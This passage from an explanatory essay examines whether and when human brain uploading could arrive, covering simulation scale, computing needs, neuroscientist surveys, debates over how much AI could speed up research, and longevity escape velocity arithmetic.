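Some of Eon's own supporters objected too. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon. He wrote that Eon had ignored his most important advice, which was not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success. These critics want uploading to work, so hostility to the idea can't explain their objections.

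### Eighty-six billion neurons with guessed wiring

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, on Japan's K supercomputer. The simulation reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes, but ran 578 times slower than real time.

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai then simulated all 86 billion neurons, with 47.8 trillion synapses, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. According to Asimov Press, the run covered about five minutes of brain time, which at the slowest speed would have taken ten hours.

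The wiring was based on scans of one researcher's brain, which were too coarse to show individual connections. The scans divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. One type of scan gave the density of neurons in each cube, and another gave the likelihood of connections between cubes. The computer then generated individual connections at random to match these measurements. It gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

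Lu and colleagues adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures. The two matched closely, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, where 1 would be perfect. The model's output also correlated at 0.66 with people's emotional ratings of the pictures. However, these scans average activity over huge numbers of neurons, so many different wirings could match them equally well. The model contains none of the researcher's memories, because a three-millimetre scan did not record them.

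### Why data matters more than hardware

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than a shortage of computing power does. The worm is the clearest example. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so computers have been powerful enough to run a basic worm model for almost as long as the map has existed, but modellers lacked the right data to put in.

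They could set those numbers by recording what every neuron does, but nobody can yet do this for any animal. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), the best recordings have covered about 80 per cent of neurons in larval zebrafish, 50 per cent in the worm, 2 per cent in the mouse, 1 per cent in the fruit fly and practically none in people. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will always be out of reach.

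Even a complete recording of a brain's activity might not be enough to build a working emulation. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Researchers can find out by switching neurons on and off with light, but this requires genetic changes that they cannot make throughout a living human brain.

Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer what neurons do mainly from how they look and which molecules they contain. Researchers plan to learn how structure relates to activity in worms, fish and flies, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. The link between a synapse's size and its strength is a first example. Nobody knows how well rules learned from a fish would apply to a person.

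More money could produce data faster, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But the European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade, and several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. Its plans included large-scale brain simulation.

Testing an emulation takes data as well. A benchmark called ZAPBench gives a model ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. No model can be expected to match perfectly, because a real brain never responds exactly the same way twice. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the first detailed roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, suggested accepting errors smaller than this natural variation. An uploaded person's emulation would have little data to be tested against, because the scan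 would have destroyed the original brain and any earlier recordings would cover only a tiny part of it.

### How much computing an emulation needs

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. In 2005 he estimated that matching the brain's abilities by any method would take 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, but that an upload would take 10^19, because copying a person would mean following the behaviour of individual neurons much more closely.

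Zanichelli and colleagues use a moderately detailed reference model, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. Each synapse takes about eight operations per step, with 10,000 steps per second. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to

8 × 10,000 × 1.7 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

The neurons add only about 2 per cent. The result is very close to Kurzweil's figure for an upload, but this is partly luck, since nobody knows whether five compartments are enough. The reference model also leaves out lasting changes to synapses, so it could not form new memories.

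| Estimate | Level of detail | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Same abilities by any method | 10^14 to 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | One calculation per signal at each connection | 2 × 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Upload of a particular person | 10^19 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Five compartments per neuron | 1.4 × 10^19 |
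| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Detailed electrical behaviour of cells | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 |

A large data centre can already approach the reference model's requirement. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI assembled Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its theoretical peak is about 10^20 operations per second, but most of that comes from circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers, which suit AI better than the sparse connections of a brain. The chips' general-purpose circuits can do about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, almost exactly what the model requires.

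In practice the model would run slower than that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Over the past two decades, peak computing speed has tripled every two years, while in the same two-year span the speed of moving data to and from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Better software could cut the computing a hundredfold by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. A typical human neuron fires only a few times a second, so a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second wastes nearly all of its work. The machine would still need enough memory to hold every synapse.

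Chip prices therefore no longer determine whether running a human-scale model of this kind is possible, but they do affect who could afford it. Asimov Press estimates that simulating a human brain with even the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million a year. If prices keep halving every 1.7 years, the annual cost would fall to $35,000 in about 23 years.

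Computing would become the obstacle again if faithful emulation turned out to depend on proteins. The highest figure in the table is nearly 80 billion times what Colossus can do with its general-purpose circuits, and at the current rate of improvement it would take about sixty years for the same money to buy that much computing. How much computing an upload needs therefore depends mostly on biological questions that experiments on small animals will have to answer.

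### What neuroscientists expect

An upload also depends on whether a preserved brain still contains the person's memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists on this question between August and October 2024. One group of 33 had published research on how brains store memories, and the other 279 had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience. The response rates were only 12.1 per cent for the first group and 7.3 per cent for the second, and about a quarter of those who responded did not finish.

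In the survey, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that brains store long-term memories mainly in connections and their strengths rather than in finer molecular detail. Fewer, 45.6 per cent, thought that at least one specific memory could in theory be read from a complete snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed.

The survey then asked people to assume that technicians had fixed a brain with chemicals and stored it at very low temperature, and that the procedure had worked perfectly. The median estimate of the chance that somebody could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. For an emulation that reproduced the original animal's remembered behaviour, the median was 40 per cent with only the preserved brain and general data about the species, and 62 per cent if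 researchers had also recorded from the animal's brain cells while it was alive.

People interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited this bias. Another possible source of bias is that Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preserving people after death. The memory specialists were less optimistic about decoding memories, with a median of 30 per cent against 50 per cent for the others, but a difference that size could easily be chance in such a small group.

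The survey also asked when somebody would first emulate each of three species. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are especially rough, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Specialists in brain emulation tend to be more optimistic. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the survey required an emulation to behave indistinguishably from the original animal.

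In a 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist gave even odds of emulating a worm by 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the singularity. But AI could not yet do much research by itself, and the respondents probably assumed that people would keep running the experiments at about the usual pace.

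## How far faster research could shorten the path to uploading

The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125, which is 99 years away. For one to exist by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, research would have to go about five times as fast from now on. That is a much smaller speedup than in claims that AI will think thousands or millions of times faster than people, but whether AI can make research five times as fast depends on how much of the research consists of thinking.

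### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that research into natural systems slows as it goes deeper, because it requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. A passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) applies it to the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation. Allen and Greaves also compared brains with birds, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the modeller also has to know how the parts work together.

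In the growth model for research, the complexity brake corresponds to a high value of β, the exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find. The history of modeling the worm fits this, because the known requirements for a faithful model have kept growing since the wiring diagram appeared in 1986.

In *Kurzweil responds*, his reply to Allen, Kurzweil (2011) argued mainly that a brain's design cannot hold more information than the genome that specifies it. By his estimate, the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concerns the brain. In his view, the brain reaches 100 trillion connections by repeating a few basic circuits an enormous number of times, so researchers need to understand the circuits, not every copy.

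This is a fair answer about brains in general, although a short description can produce something hard to predict. The equations for the weather fit on a page, but nobody can forecast rain a month ahead. Kurzweil's answer is much weaker for one person's brain. He accepted in the same reply that experience and learning add a great deal of information, and an upload has to preserve that information.

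According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a key disagreement between the two sides is whether this kind of understanding grows exponentially. Neither side measured that growth. Kurzweil came closest in his 2002 exchange with More, where he said researchers had satisfactorily reverse-engineered at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions and would finish by 2029. If "several hundred" means 300, the count had to double only every seven and a half years to meet that date. But there is no agreed test for "satisfactorily", so nobody can say what the count is today.

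According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. AI developers have since taken the third route, with very little help from neuroscience, and their models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They did not need the deep scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves, in extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, thought the software would require. The third route won't work for uploading, because the result has to be the person being uploaded. The complexity brake is therefore still a good argument against early uploading, though it has turned out to be a poor one against AI.

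### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly's objection would hold even if research never got harder. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium, he imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He says that not much would happen the next day.

Kelly quotes a scenario in which such a machine solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories and has working nanotechnology a few days later. He calls the assumption behind it "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without gathering evidence. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but somebody has to check the simulation against real cells, which still run at their normal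 speed.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that researchers can speed up experimental research by running experiments faster, using less material, running many at once, and choosing better ones. One screening machine already tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The essay also argues that people often overlook what they could work out from things they already have. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight with people aboard was in 1783.

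Running experiments in parallel saves time only if they are independent. If each takes two months and depends on the result of the last, a thousand robots finish no sooner than one. *Think Twice* predicts that simulation will avoid this delay by running tens of millions of times faster than the real world. But simulations of the molecules in a synapse still run far slower than real time. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues simulated about 1,000 molecules in a single spine, one of the tiny bumps on a neuron where synapses form. Simulating ten seconds of the spine's activity took about ten days on one machine, so an hour would take about ten years. AI may well find shortcuts, but experimenters would have to test those too.

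Protein folding supports both sides. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold, which was far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over about fifty years. Computation replaced much of the experimental work once experimenters had supplied enough data. Neuroscientists have no comparable archive of how human synapses change over days or weeks, so someone would have to create one.

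### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly and his critics in a 2024 essay, also called *Machines of Loving Grace* but unrelated to Becker's book. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He then asks what would limit research once intelligence is no longer scarce, just as a lack of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots. The table applies his five limits to uploading.

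| Limit | Amodei's example | In uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Neurons grown in a dish need months to mature |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements | Few measurements exist of how synapses change over weeks |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three orbiting bodies far ahead | A brain and its copy would soon diverge, so testers cannot demand an exact match |
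| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to follow the law | The scan destroys the brain |
| Physical laws | Erasing a bit takes a minimum of energy | Tissue scatters the light a microscope needs |

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen, because intelligent machines will look for ways around them. An experiment that now requires a live animal might later need only cells. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Amodei estimates that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

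Uploading needs discoveries of this kind, so Amodei's argument is encouraging. But he writes that uploading, though almost certainly possible in principle, probably will not happen within the five to ten years he discusses, because technical and social obstacles would remain even with powerful AI.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for all of those years. Amodei had already argued in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people expect, because extra intelligence brings diminishing gains when other things limit research.

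### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a fraction s of a project cannot go any faster, and AI makes the rest go k times as fast. The whole project then goes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 90 per cent of a project speeds up a hundredfold and 10 per cent not at all, the result is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2.

| Share that cannot speed up | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
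|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the middle row, making AI infinitely fast instead of a hundred times as fast barely changes the result. Reducing the share of the remaining work that cannot be sped up makes far more difference. The fivefold gain that would bring the survey's date forward to 2045 is possible if that share is no more than about 19 per cent. To finish in one year, it would have to fall to 1 per cent.

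Nobody knows the share for brain emulation. The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a clever researcher might drop half of them. Adding up the time needed for the physical steps that would remain is more informative.

### A schedule that starts with superintelligence

One rough schedule from 2026 supposes that AI far better than any human scientist arrives tomorrow and has about $10 billion to spend on equipment. Tracing neurons through images, correcting the mistakes and planning experiments would then take almost no time. Three physical steps would remain, and they would mostly have to be done one after another.

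The AI first has to learn how neurons change with use. It has laboratories grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, then preserve them and measure what has changed. Each batch takes one to three months to mature before experiments can start, and the AI needs at least two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them. This step takes three to six months if simulations replace most of the experiments and six to twelve months if they don't.

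The laboratory next tests the method on a mouse. Scanning a person's brain destroys it, so if the method misses an important molecule, the laboratory needs to find out on an animal. It scans the mouse, runs the emulation, compares its behaviour with that of real mice and corrects the method. With one or two repeats, this takes two to four months.

The human scan takes another two to four months. Robots or technicians cut the brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks. They soak every block in gel, swell it twice, stain it and put it under a microscope. One block takes four or five days, most of it spent waiting for chemical reactions, and the chemistry for a whole brain takes at least several weeks no matter how many robots there are.

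| Step | Shortest, in months | Longest, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change | 3 | 12 |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2 | 4 |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 20 |

The schedule's own summary is six months at the most optimistic, which requires some overlap between the steps, and plausibly more than twelve.

The number of microscopes is based on LICONN, a method that combines tissue expansion with light microscopy. With an ordinary research microscope, it imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. At that speed, scanning a human brain in one year would take almost 900,000 microscopes. A newer design collects data 56 times as fast, which cuts the number to about 16,000. Their parts might cost $1–2 billion. The whole scan would cost about $4 billion, far less than even the lowest estimate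 scaled up from mouse projects.

### What the schedule takes for granted

The newer microscopes do not yet produce images sharp enough to trace every connection. Unless engineers can combine their speed with LICONN's resolution, imaging one brain would take 16,000 ordinary microscopes 56 years.

The microscopes also have to be ready in time. Scanning in three months instead of a year would require about 64,000 of them, and manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. A few thousand workers could assemble the 64,000 in six months if they had enough cameras, lasers and precision stages. To keep to the schedule, somebody would have to order everything at the start, before results from the mouse showed whether the method worked.

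Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. Experimenters worked out the classic spike-timing rule from roughly a hundred recordings, but the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and nobody has worked out the full rules for even one. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million $5–10 billion. Enough laboratories could make either number of measurements in a year.

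More seriously, some rules may take longer to observe than the schedule allows. Observing how a synapse behaves over a year takes a year, unless a simulation already contains the right rule. Neurons a few months old may also behave differently from adult ones, since the human cortex keeps maturing into a person's twenties. Cells in a dish do not sleep, and the brain does much of its memory processing during sleep. If the AI had to follow living animals for two years to learn the slow rules, the total would be closer to three years than one.

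A cautious programme would include monkeys after the mouse and before the first person. It would also need permission. Kurzweil told More in 2002 that ethical and legal obstacles are like stones in a river, and that progress flows around them. Amodei, by contrast, says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Both can be right, because technology as a whole can advance even if one particular technology never arrives. Destroying a living volunteer's brain would be illegal almost everywhere today, so the first subjects would probably be people who had just died, whose brains start to deteriorate within minutes.

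### Checking that the person is still there

The schedule is weakest on checking whether the emulation worked. Testing a few seconds of behaviour is quick, but an upload also has to keep decades of memories and a recognisable character, and there would be no original left to compare it with.

Researchers could test memory in mice fairly quickly. They might train one group to fear the smell of almonds and another the smell of mint, scan both, and see whether people who didn't know which training each mouse had received could sort the emulations correctly. A human volunteer could write down a hundred facts that nobody else knew and seal the list in an envelope. If the emulation got most of them right, it would almost certainly have memories from the scanned brain.

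Character is harder to test, because small chemical changes can alter how a person feels and learns while leaving them able to talk sensibly. Some antidepressants change people's emotional responses, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could be like someone on a drug that never wears off, and its friends might take months or years to notice.

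Running the emulation faster would help only a little. It simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and thousands of chips have to exchange results after each step. With current connections between chips, the limit looks like about five times normal speed, so twenty years of the emulation's life would still take four years. Better hardware could raise the limit, but it would first have to be built and tested.

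How long a test should run depends on its purpose. A research team might be satisfied after a few months that it had emulated a human brain. Someone deciding whether to be scanned might want to see earlier volunteers remain themselves for ten years, and faster research cannot shorten that wait by much. A dying person has less to lose and could reasonably accept weaker evidence.

### Dates without superintelligence

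Forecasts that do not assume superintelligent AI span most of a century. Schons writes in Asimov Press that readers of his essay will plausibly live to see the first human brain running on a computer. If researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He thinks the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. He expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

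*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Anders Sandberg's median date for the technology is 2064. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might upload their brains within a century but thought it less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

| Forecast | Date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
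| Kurzweil, 2002 | 2029 | The human brain fully reverse-engineered |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Early 2040s | Nanobots copy the data in a living brain |
| Schons | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later | First human emulation |
| Sandberg | 2064 | Median date for the technology |
| Survey of neuroscientists | 2125 | Even odds of a human emulation |
| Schedule from 2026 | 6 to 20 months after superintelligent AI | First human emulation |

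These dates are for different achievements. Only the date Kurzweil gave in 2024 is explicitly for copying a particular person, while Schons's emulation could be of a generic human brain. Kurzweil's date also assumes powerful AI, but it depends on nanobots working inside a living brain, which the 2026 schedule does not require.

The last row has no year because it depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrived in 2030 and uploading took five years instead of one, to allow for slow regulation, monkey experiments and a shortage of microscopes, the first human emulation would come in 2035, before Kurzweil's date. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks most of the delays are avoidable can therefore be more optimistic than Kurzweil about uploading. Amodei's longer estimate is consistent with this, since the AI he describes is only somewhat better than the best humans and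 has to work with society as it is.

### Whether anyone would still want to build one

If superintelligent AI comes first, the economic case for emulations mostly disappears. Renting the roughly 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, while a senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost $8,000. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model, and by then the models would be better at nearly every job.

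Cheaper chips would not change this much, because they would make AI cheaper too. A company that wanted thinking done would buy AI.

Unlike companies buying labour, people who want to go on living can't use a better AI model in place of an emulation, because their alternative is death. A few could already afford $350 million a year, and many more could if AI made the world much richer. Scientists would also have reasons to want emulations, which Schons thinks could be used to study the brain and to try out experiments before running them on animals. Those uses could be enough to keep emulation research going, but a generic brain would do for most of it. The extra work of preserving one person's memories would depend on people who wanted to be uploaded.

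All of this assumes that people decide what the research is for. In the 2026 schedule, a superintelligent system spends about $10 billion on a project that benefits a few people. It would do so only if it were under human control or cared about what those people wanted. Otherwise, faster research would not bring uploading any closer for them, however quickly the neurons matured. Governments might pause AI development to avoid that outcome, and neuroscience would then advance at closer to the pace the survey's respondents expected.

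## Living long enough for uploading to arrive

Someone who dies in 2040 gains nothing from a technique that first works in 2045. Forecasts for human brain emulation range from the 2030s into the next century, so whether people alive today can use it depends on how old they are and how fast medicine improves. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, and he has a plan to live that long.

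### Kurzweil's bridges

The plan is a series of "bridges", each keeping a person alive until the next is ready. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman set out the first three in their 2004 book *Fantastic Voyage*. The first bridge is the medicine of the day, along with diet, exercise and many supplements. The second is biotechnology, meaning drugs and gene therapies that change how the body works.

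The third bridge is nanotechnology. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan* (2024), an extract from Kurzweil's latest book, he expects medical nanorobots to arrive in the 2030s. They would circulate in the blood, destroy germs and cancers, and adjust hormones, oxygen and nutrients well enough to replace most organs. He thinks people will largely have overcome disease and ageing by the end of that decade. The fourth bridge is the move beyond biology. He expects that in the mid-2040s the digital part of a person's thinking will be powerful enough to model the biological part, and people will back themselves up as they now back up their files.

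The plan is more reasonable than a search for one cure because no single bridge has to keep people alive forever. But each has to keep them alive until the next is ready, and the third needs machines that have the same problems of size and power as Kurzweil's brain-scanning nanobots.

Kurzweil expects the second bridge to take people to longevity escape velocity. In 2001 he thought this was less than ten years away. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he told an audience in Texas in 2024 that diligent people would reach it by 2029, and when someone asked whether anyone in the room would live to 500, he answered "Absolutely". By July 2026, when he was 78, his date had moved to about 2032, as reported in Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. His estimate of the time remaining had therefore grown from five years to six. He has also given a range of 2029 to 2035, which covers both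 dates. In 2009 he made a more personal forecast, that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, and this has already failed.

His case for a date this early rests on simulation. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032* quotes him telling an interviewer that by 2030 computers would generate millions of possible treatments and test them on "simulated humans". Trials that now take years would take hours. But Kelly's objection to thinkism applies here too, since a drug's effect over twenty years takes about twenty years to observe. Patients could benefit before there was proof, but their doctors would be guessing which of the promising drugs lengthened life.

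### A threshold at 10 per cent

In *Escape Velocity*, Aubrey de Grey (2004) worked out how fast medicine would have to improve. At the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine cut death rates at every age by 10 per cent a year, a woman would face about the same risk at 61 and 62 as she had at 60. Her remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking, and faster cuts would make it grow.

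A small model shows what happens on either side of this rate. A 60-year-old has a 1 per cent risk of dying in the coming year. Ageing raises the risk by 10 per cent a year, and medicine lowers it by a fraction r. After t years the yearly risk is

0.01 × e^((0.1 − r)t).

Adding up the risk over time gives the chance of surviving to any date.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Yearly risk after 20 years | Time until half have died | Share who never die of ageing |
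|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 21 years | None |
| 2% | 5.0% | 23 to 24 years | None |
| 5% | 2.7% | 30 years | None |
| 8% | 1.5% | 43 years | None |
| 10% | 1.0% | 69 years | None |
| 11% | 0.8% | 118 years | 37% |
| 12% | 0.7% | Never | 61% |

When r is above 10 per cent, the risk shrinks so quickly that its total over an endless future is finite, like the energy needed to leave the Earth. The total is 0.01/(r − 0.1). At 12 per cent it is 0.5, so a fraction e^(−0.5) of the group, or about 61 per cent, survives indefinitely. The 10 per cent rate is a true threshold, which a plain exponential curve does not have.

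Slow progress adds little to lifespan in this model. The first two percentage points add less than three years of life, while going from 8 to 10 per cent adds 26. Medicine could therefore make much of the progress needed to reach the threshold while extending life only slightly. The required pace would also be hard to sustain. After fifty years, people aged 110 would need to have a death rate no higher than that of 60-year-olds today.

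De Grey concluded that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. This follows from the arithmetic. If progress is exactly 10 per cent a year, each person's annual risk of death stays where it was when the progress began. In the model, people aged 40 stay at a risk of 0.14 per cent, and half of them live another 500 years. People aged 80 stay at 7.4 per cent, and half of them die within ten years.

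Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032. If death rates began falling by 10 per cent a year then, an average person of his age in the model would face a constant 11 per cent risk of death each year and have about a 24 per cent chance of living until 2045. Longevity escape velocity would therefore not be enough for him, and he would also need treatments that made his body younger.

Many younger people, by contrast, could live to see uploading without any medical progress if it arrives early. The next table uses the same model with death rates held at their present level. The three dates are Kurzweil's for the singularity, Sandberg's median for brain emulation, and the year by which the median neuroscientist gave it a 50% chance.

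| Age in 2026 | Alive in 2045 | Alive in 2064 | Alive in 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 92% | Almost none |
| 40 | 93% | 55% | Almost none |
| 60 | 57% | 1.3% | None |
| 80 | 1.5% | None | None |

Among people who trust Kurzweil's date, a student can easily accept the fifth premise, but a pensioner will find it very hard. If the neuroscientists are right, almost nobody alive today will see a human emulation unless ageing slows dramatically.

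### How fast death rates are falling

According to the US Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), death rates at ages 65 and over fell by an average of 0.77 per cent a year between 1900 and 2024, a thirteenth of the 10 per cent a year that escape velocity requires. Over the whole period, they fell by about 62 per cent. Escape velocity would require a fall of that size roughly every ten years. Vaccines, antibiotics and clean water greatly reduced deaths among children under 15, but even their death rates fell by only 2.83 per cent a year.

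In the central projection by the Social Security Administration's actuaries, death rates among people over 65 fall by 0.69 per cent a year until 2100. In their most favourable one, the rates fall by 1.15 per cent a year. Preventing deaths from one disease leaves people alive to get another. *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the actuaries' background paper, reports that since 1979 deaths from cardiovascular disease have fallen by about 2.1 per cent a year, while recorded death rates from dementia have risen by around 7 per cent a year.

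Kurzweil says that research already gives people back about four months for every year they live, according to 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site. This is close to the pace of the twentieth century, when life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by roughly three years a decade. But much of that gain came from saving children, which doesn't lengthen the life of someone who is already 60. The same article cites an American life table in which a man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average and a man of 61 has 21.04, so medicine would have to add nine months a year to keep his remaining life expectancy constant. With death rates falling at 0.77 per cent, it adds about three weeks a year.

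Life expectancy is rising more slowly than it used to. In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a study of life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports that life expectancy rose by 6.5 years in the eight countries and Hong Kong, but in most places the gains shrank. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in Hong Kong in 2019 can expect to reach 100, compared with 3.1 and 1.3 per cent in the United States.

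Olshansky had predicted the slowdown in 1990, when he thought average life expectancy was very unlikely to pass 85. In November 2026 he called longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography".

Figures of this kind apply one year's death rates to every age, so they don't track the lives of any actual group of people. Another method follows people born in the same year and allows for the death rate at each age to fall over their lifetimes. José Andrade and two colleagues did this in 2025 for 23 rich countries, using six forecasting methods. According to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025), people born in each year from 1900 to 1938 could expect to live about five and a half months longer than those born the year before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the gain drops to between two and a half and three and a half months, and no birth year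 in the study reaches an average lifespan of 100. Even if adult survival improved twice as fast as forecast, the gain would not return to its earlier pace.

This is good evidence about where present medicine is heading, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of medicine, because all six methods extend past trends. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, agrees that nothing slowed human ageing between 1990 and 2019, but adds that no health programme in those years was trying to. Olshansky and colleagues also leave open the possibility of treatments that act on ageing itself.

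Social causes, as well as biology, hold down life expectancy. *Progress Stalled* (2025), a review of mortality in rich countries, argues that social causes now keep many of these countries below the life expectancy that the best performers have already achieved. Fixing those causes would save many lives, but it would only raise the lagging countries to the level of Japan or Switzerland.

### Repairing old mice

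De Grey accepts that ordinary medicine will not reach the threshold. He sorts the damage that builds up in ageing bodies into seven types, and wants to repair it while leaving the body's chemistry otherwise alone. He thinks the first repairs need only keep people alive until better ones are available. If treatments give a 60-year-old another twenty or thirty years, researchers have that long to improve the treatments.

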